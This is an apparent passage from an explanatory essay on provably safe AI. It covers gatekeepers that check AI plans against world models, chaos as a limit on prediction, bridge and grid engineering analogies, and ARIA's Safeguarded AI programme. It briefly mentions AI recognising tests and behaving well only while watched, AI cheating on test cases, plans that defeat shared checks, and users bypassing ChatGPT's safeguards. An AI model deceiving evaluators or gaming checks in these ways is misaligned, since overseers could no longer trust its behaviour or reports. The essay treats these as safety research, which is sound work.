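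Short horizons make each proof easier because errors have less time to grow. Ghosh describes a data-centre cooling system from the early 2010s that calculated limits on its prediction errors before using the predictions. It combined about a hundred temperature measurements with a small set of typical temperature patterns. Ghosh acknowledges that the guarantees in this line of work lasted only seconds and that engineers had to recalibrate the models for each installation.

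Checking a few seconds ahead is enough for many valves and motors, but some harm accumulates slowly. A gatekeeper that checks plans only one day ahead might let a hydroelectric company release a little extra water every day until the reservoir is empty in August. The gatekeeper can prevent this by requiring each short plan to end in a state from which the backup can continue safely for as long as necessary. This still requires a long-term guarantee, but for a simple backup instead of a powerful AI. That guarantee may be easy to prove for a tank with a float switch, but for a reservoir it depends on future rainfall.

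### Designing systems to be verifiable

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Omohundro, calls for building safety into physical, digital and social infrastructure as well as into AI. Omohundro argues that engineers already manage the world's complexity by choosing designs they can analyse. Bridge engineers, for example, use standard components and follow design codes that require margins for uncertain loads and materials, so they don't have to model every possible arrangement of steel.

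The basic strength check in the main American bridge code multiplies the weight of the structure by 1.25 and the traffic load by 1.75. A part that carries 100 tonnes of the bridge's own weight and 60 tonnes of traffic must therefore be strong enough for 125 + 105 = 230 tonnes, although the expected total is 160. The extra steel costs money, but the bridge still carries traffic. Most bridges are also naturally stable, so bending slightly doesn't increase the load.

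The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was an exception. It collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of less than 70 kilometres per hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but not for a twisting motion that took energy from the wind and grew. In terms of the balancing machine, they had chosen a generous *W* but assumed that *a* was negative when in those conditions it was positive. Design codes can improve after failures, and bridge engineers now test for this motion. If an AI system causes a catastrophe, there may be no opportunity to make similar improvements afterwards.

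Goldhaber and Omohundro want to formalise each engineering discipline and connect its rules to fundamental physics. Omohundro warns that the existing rules may not hold against an adversary, who could, for example, tamper with the manufacture of steel beams so that they fail in unexpected ways. Advocates of provable safety also argue that better design could have prevented the Baltimore bridge collapse. The ship could have had an anchor that dropped automatically when its power failed, and tugboats could have guided it out of the port. These measures would have made the bridge safer without anyone having to predict how a particular generator would fail.

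Power grids could benefit most from this approach, because people design nearly all the equipment. Manufacturers could publish their control code in a form that verifiers can use, and regulators could require wider voltage margins and a standard response to disturbances. Engineers could also divide a large grid into areas joined by direct-current links, which carry power without requiring the areas to be synchronized. Québec connects to its neighbours mainly through such links, and it largely escaped the blackout that hit about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario in 2003. But separation limits how much help neighbours can give. Texas has only weak links to other grids and could import little power when its own plants failed in the freeze of February 2021. Much existing equipment will also stay in service for decades, so a verifier would have to handle both old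 and new designs.

In chip fabrication, engineers can choose simple safety interlocks and scheduling rules, but they have less freedom to simplify the chemistry. Atomic layer etching is one promising option. A gas changes only the top layer of the material, then gentle ion bombardment removes that layer. Each reaction largely stops by itself, so small errors in timing or gas flow matter much less than in ordinary plasma etching. But the process is slow. If a cycle takes 30 seconds and removes half a nanometre, etching a hole 10 micrometres deep takes about a week. Manufacturers can accept this for a few delicate layers, but hardly for the deepest holes in a memory chip.

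Biologists can redesign some organisms, but they start with cells they don't fully understand. In 2015 two American groups engineered *E. coli* to depend on amino acids not found in nature, so that the bacteria should die if they escape from a laboratory. One group grew about 100 billion cells and found none that could survive without these amino acids. This is strong evidence that such survivors are rare, but it is still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as 3 in 100 billion. At that rate, an industrial tank of 10¹⁵ cells would contain about 30,000 survivors, and natural selection would favour them wherever the amino acids ran out.

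Human bodies are even harder, because medicine has to work with the bodies people already have. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that careful engineering begins with an idea that established science strongly suggests will work. Engineers can work this way on a space probe, but not on a contagious virus meant to reverse ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. The approved list for DNA synthesis machines avoids this difficulty by making the machine verifiable and leaving people to judge which sequences are harmless.

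Nobody can redesign the atmosphere to make it predictable, but engineers can build structures that depend less on forecasts. An ungated spillway, for example, is a low section of a dam over which water starts to flow when the reservoir gets too full. No operator or computer has to open it. The outflow in cubic metres per second is roughly

*Q* = 2*LH*^(3/2),

where *L* is the width of the spillway and *H* is the height of the water above its lip, both in metres. If the spillway is 100 metres wide and the inflow never exceeds 1,500 cubic metres per second, the water rises at most 3.8 metres above the lip, however long the flood lasts. If the worst flood is really 20 percent larger, the water rises to 4.3 metres. Engineers still have to estimate the largest flood, but with this design they can protect against a 20 percent error by making the dam half a metre higher.

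## Will more capable AI make these domains modelable?

Engineers can't redesign the atmosphere or a patient's body as they can a spillway or a voltage rule. The remaining hope for modelling them is better AI. AI has already made proofs much easier to find, but it has done far less to fill in missing measurements, and it can't remove chaos.

Dalrymple and colleagues also gave two general replies to people who think the world is too complex to model. First, they argued that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. Second, they argued that if no model is good enough, every other approach to AI safety has the same problem.

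### What a dangerous plan requires

Many of the scenarios that most worry AI safety researchers involve an AI that devises a complicated plan and carries it out reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if AI systems can become powerful enough to be seriously dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible to create.

This argument is most convincing for plans that have to work the first time. If an AI designed a new kind of machine and the first one built worked, that would be very hard to explain unless the AI had an accurate model of the machine. A verifier could in principle use a similar model.

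Other plans can succeed with much less foresight. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argued that chaos limits prediction at any level of intelligence, because even a perfect reasoner has to start from imperfect measurements. Heninger (2023) illustrated this with a simplified pinball machine, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round bumpers. Each has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 centimetres wide. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*, the ball hits the curved bumper where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles that angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next bumper, the error is at least

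(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Aiming a thousand times more precisely, if physics allowed it, would make only about four more bounces predictable.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses this kind of result to dismiss stories in which an AI plans very far ahead. In one such story, an AI in a sealed box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with the construction of deadly nanofactories. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because chaos would make some link in it unpredictable.

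Good pinball players, however, don't need to predict 12 bounces. Heninger notes that professionals keep the ball away from the bumpers by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Readers who discussed the essay under the title *You can't predict a game of pinball* thought this undermined its larger conclusion about the limits of intelligence. One quoted a remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Another argued that fast control can make up for poor prediction, citing the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. The plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast, fairly simple controllers can hold it in place.

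*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also imply that humans can't plan, though they do so in the same chaotic world. Heninger and Johnson make a weaker claim than their critics suggest, since they accept that intelligence remains useful in a chaotic world.

The critics wanted to show that AI could be dangerous despite chaos. If they are right, the danger from AI is weaker evidence that accurate models are possible than Dalrymple and colleagues suppose. An AI that can correct its course every few minutes needs only a rough idea of what will happen next. It may also succeed by trial and error. If a fraudulent email deceives one recipient in a hundred, 300 independent emails have a 95 percent chance of deceiving at least one person, and the sender doesn't need to predict who.

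The pinball players' strategy of keeping the ball away from the bumpers could also help a verifier, because a plan is easier to check when the model has to cover only the flippers and the ramp. In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader suggested that an aligned AI would make plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A gatekeeper could enforce this by rejecting all other plans, as long as it can tell which parts of the world a plan will leave undisturbed.

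### One way to succeed, many ways to do harm

Even an AI that predicts accurately may not know enough to prove that its plan is safe. Suppose it designs a molecule to kill a parasite. The AI has to be right about one effect on the parasite to succeed, but proving that the molecule is safe for patients requires ruling out every harmful effect on the human body, including effects on proteins whose function nobody knows.

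The same asymmetry helps an attacker. If there are 1,000 ways to disable a power grid and an AI understands ten of them, the AI is dangerous, but its knowledge would help defenders block only those ten. A proponent could reply that a gatekeeper doesn't have to block all 1,000 in advance, because it examines one proposed plan at a time and can reject any plan whose effects it can't predict. This is a good reply for the grid if the AI can act only through the gatekeeper. It doesn't help much with the molecule, because the gatekeeper knows what the AI proposes but still can't work out what the molecule would do in the body.

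An accurate model inside an AI may also be unreadable to people. A pilot can land a plane in a crosswind without being able to write down the equations, and an AI's skill may likewise be spread over billions of numbers in a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest using nondeterminism instead, so that the model allows a range of possible actions without assigning them probabilities. This keeps the model readable but makes it more conservative.

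Dalrymple and colleagues also consider doing without a separate world model. Researchers would instead extract the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, in a readable form and prove things about that. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that this would often be harder, since a good strategy for chess, for example, is much more complicated than the rules of the game. The water tower's float switch, by contrast, is a very simple policy, while the town that draws the water is complicated. But proving that the switch opens the valve below 3 metres doesn't prove that the tower will never run dry, because that also depends on how much water the town uses.

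Also, if a dangerous AI is the first evidence that an accurate model can exist, the evidence comes too late for anyone to use the model to check that AI. So the argument gives some reason to expect good models of whatever a dangerous AI has to get right on the first attempt, but much less reason to expect that people will have them in time or that they will cover everything else the AI's actions might affect.

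### If no model is good enough, does anything else work?

Every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and any of them could be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model just makes those beliefs explicit. They conclude that if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

This is plausible if "ensure" means a guarantee, but people often rely on weaker assurance. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has a severe reaction. Doctors can then be 95 percent confident that the rate of severe reactions is below about 1 in 1,000, as long as future patients resemble those in the trial. That assumption is far smaller than a formal model of the human body. The trial also accounts for mechanisms that biologists haven't discovered, because they are present in the patients'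 bodies, whereas a model would leave them out. Testing the real system can therefore provide some assurance even when unknown mechanisms prevent a proof.

Such evidence is fragile, though. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. It probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. An AI, unlike a patient's liver, may also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Even without deception, testers can miss a great deal. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

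Developers can combine several imperfect checks. If each of three checks misses one dangerous plan in ten, and the misses are independent, only one dangerous plan in 1,000 gets past all three. If any plan that fools one check also fools the others, one in ten still gets through. Developers therefore have to justify assuming independence, which is hard when the plans come from an AI that may be looking for weaknesses the checks share.

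Another option is to limit what the AI can access. One participant in the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* compared this to controlling a fire's fuel supply without understanding the fire. An AI without laboratory equipment or experimental data would find it much harder to make a dangerous organism, and its keepers could enforce that restriction without a model of biology. They would still need to understand locks, networks and the people who might be persuaded to help the AI. They would also lose any useful work the AI could do in a laboratory.

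Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods, from ordinary tests to formal proofs, partly because nobody knows when AI systems will reach each level of danger. They expect the most capable systems to need more than testing, and they compare this to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but it also shows that society accepts a failure rate well above zero when each failure does limited damage. The argument that all methods need a model is strongest for disasters that nobody could recover from, because a small remaining risk matters much more there.

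### Proofs have become cheaper

The effort needed to find proofs has fallen more than any other obstacle. In 2009, researchers completed a proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. In 2026, AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced, which has a version in Lean. Dalrymple pointed out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that machine-checked proofs are also a good training task for AI. An AI can sometimes pass a set of test cases by cheating, but a proof has to cover every case.

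Verifiers also have more and more work to do. Ammann wrote in the Safeguarded AI programme's May 2026 thesis that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. She cites a test in which one AI model, working alone, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She also thinks existing proof software, designed for human users, needs rebuilding so that many agents can work on very large proofs in parallel.

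For physical systems, AI could help most by finding certificates that people have missed, such as functions that prove a power grid is stable. In 2013, a computer search found these functions only for models of two or three generators with losses. Ammann hopes to train neural networks to serve as such functions and have a trusted program check each one, which could extend proofs to much larger grids. This wouldn't make the hardest cases of a PSPACE-complete problem easy, and no AI can prove that a system is safe if the model allows it to become unsafe.

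### Writing knowledge down in a formal language

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using language models to translate the mathematical literature into formal statements and to write world models as programs. AI systems are now much better at this kind of translation, but checking the result is harder than checking a proof. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from a model of an electrical transformer, but confirming that the transformer near Granada has the ratio the model assumes requires evidence from outside the model.

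This difference may explain why AI has advanced faster on proofs than on models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first evaluations of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading AI agents. Newer agents may do better, so Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations regularly. The evaluations didn't involve physical modelling, but deciding what to include in a model of a grid or a cell is also open-ended, because no program can check whether the answer is right.

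One partial check on a formal model is to translate it back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. This can catch mistakes in translation, but not mistakes in the original or facts that nobody wrote down. When engineers formalised the rules for Rotterdam's storm barrier, the barrier's experts had to explain that the system should carry on if a confirmation never arrives. Ammann expects that people will mainly have to audit specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Her programme is therefore funding tools that point out hidden assumptions and look for counterexamples.

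### Faster simulation and new mechanisms

Neural networks have made many simulations much faster, including those of molecules, plasma chambers and the weather. More speed would help biologists a great deal. Simulating one second of the motion of a million atoms takes 27 years on Anton 3, and a thousandfold speedup would cut that to ten days. But even with the same speedup, two graphics processors would need 49 years to simulate three million lives of the minimal cell, enough to show that an event has a chance below one in a million. A fast neural network also adds its own error, which a verifier has to bound as well.

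AI is also helping biologists guess what unknown parts of a cell do. It has helped suggest functions for a quarter of the minimal cell's 56 most obscure proteins, but biologists still have to test each guess. Suppose it takes nine months to form a good hypothesis and three months to test it in a laboratory. Even if AI produces the hypothesis instantly, the whole process becomes only four times faster unless the experiments speed up too. Automated laboratories can run more experiments at once, but they can't make slow-growing cells divide sooner.

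Kapoor and colleagues discuss the same bottleneck in medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to look for ways to speed up testing instead of treating the delay as fixed, and they mention computer simulation as one possibility. Simulation could save a lot of time in testing for effects that scientists already understand. But it can replace a trial completely only if the model includes every mechanism that might harm a patient, and one purpose of a trial is to reveal mechanisms nobody has thought of.

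### Data that nobody recorded

AI can make better use of existing measurements. For example, it could read the settings of every solar plant on a grid and flag those that disagree with the planners' model, which would have found many of the mismatches in North America. It could also work out where a new sensor would be most informative. But it can't check settings that plant owners don't share, and choosing a location for a sensor doesn't help if nobody can place one there, such as at the bottom of a hole during etching.

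Future AI can't go back and take measurements that nobody made at the time, such as the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation in 1900. A better statistical method might narrow the range of plausible values, but no AI can distinguish between two histories that would have left the same records.

### What intelligence can do about chaos

AI has helped least with predicting chaotic systems, because the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of intelligence. Learned weather models forecast better than older ones on many measures, but nobody has used them to predict a particular storm months ahead.

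Heninger and Johnson explain that statistical prediction can also fail. The statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably over time, and other systems can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed, but it couldn't recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

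Better AI could still help people cope with chaotic systems. It might find more proofs like Tucker's, which establish permanent properties of a chaotic system without a long forecast. It could also react faster, leaving errors less time to grow. AI Impacts considers even the weather partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but anyone trying to control it would have to adjust their actions daily as new uncertainties grew. A gatekeeper for such a scheme could certify only the next few days at a time.

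### How ARIA's programme changed

The Safeguarded AI programme, which had a total budget of £59 million, set out to test some of this in practice. In its call for application projects, ARIA (2024) described the aim as a general method for producing AI agents and decision-support tools that manage cyber-physical systems (machinery and infrastructure run by software) with quantitative guarantees. The call's tender notice listed possible applications in energy systems, infectious disease, weather and climate prediction, flight dynamics and robots that work near people. ARIA offered £5.4 million for a first phase with ten teams and planned another £8.4 million for a second phase about a year later.

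The first phase was mostly preparation, such as finding out what customers needed, collecting data and designing tests. One team, SAILS, studied the supply chains that deliver medicines. According to ARIA, it interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products.

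Another team, at the University of Oxford, worked on power grids. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes how millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries are too numerous for one central computer to schedule. AI agents that learn to cooperate could coordinate them, but grid operators won't adopt these agents without safety guarantees. In 2026 the team published a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits. It also showed how AI data centres could help steady a grid's frequency by quickly adjusting the power their processors use. These are useful control methods, but the team's list of key outputs includes no formal certificate for a working grid. The team was preparing for a gatekeeper that other parts of the programme still had to develop, so the lack of a certificate doesn't mean the project failed.

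In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million grant for a single organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, and put the money into mathematical tools that any AI could use. Dalrymple explained in the ARIA interview that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce would probably soon arrive without it. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

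ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications but let the first-phase projects continue to their planned end. The projects were meant to show a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed developers might keep the most dangerous AI systems from becoming openly available, and ARIA judged that rapid progress had proved this assumption wrong. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

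Ammann gave a further reason in the May 2026 thesis. The programme had hoped to help build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, but this now seemed less likely to happen in time. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, where Ammann considers the need urgent because AI is making attacks easier. Formal methods also have a good record there. Components such as seL4 have withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter.

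None of these reasons is that physical systems proved too hard to model. The thesis still lists energy dispatch, flight dynamics, clinical trials and climate prediction among possible applications, and Ammann wants to move into physical systems as the tools improve. In August 2026, 15 of ARIA's 22 theory projects were still running, several of them on ways to model uncertain systems. But the cancellation removed a planned test of whether the approach works on physical systems. The programme ends in late 2027, so it may finish without much evidence either way.

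For scientific models, such as those of climate, epidemics and ecosystems, Ammann proposes the more modest goal of making them easier to audit and combine, not letting an AI act on them without supervision. Because the causes are uncertain and the evidence comes in many forms, she suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. In a climate model, for example, a verifier could check that the heat leaving the ocean equals the heat entering the atmosphere from below. This would catch real mistakes, especially when different teams have built the two parts, but it wouldn't show whether the closure for clouds is right. The forecasters' equation for the fish in the pond would also pass, because it doesn't contradict itself, even though the fish follow a different equation.
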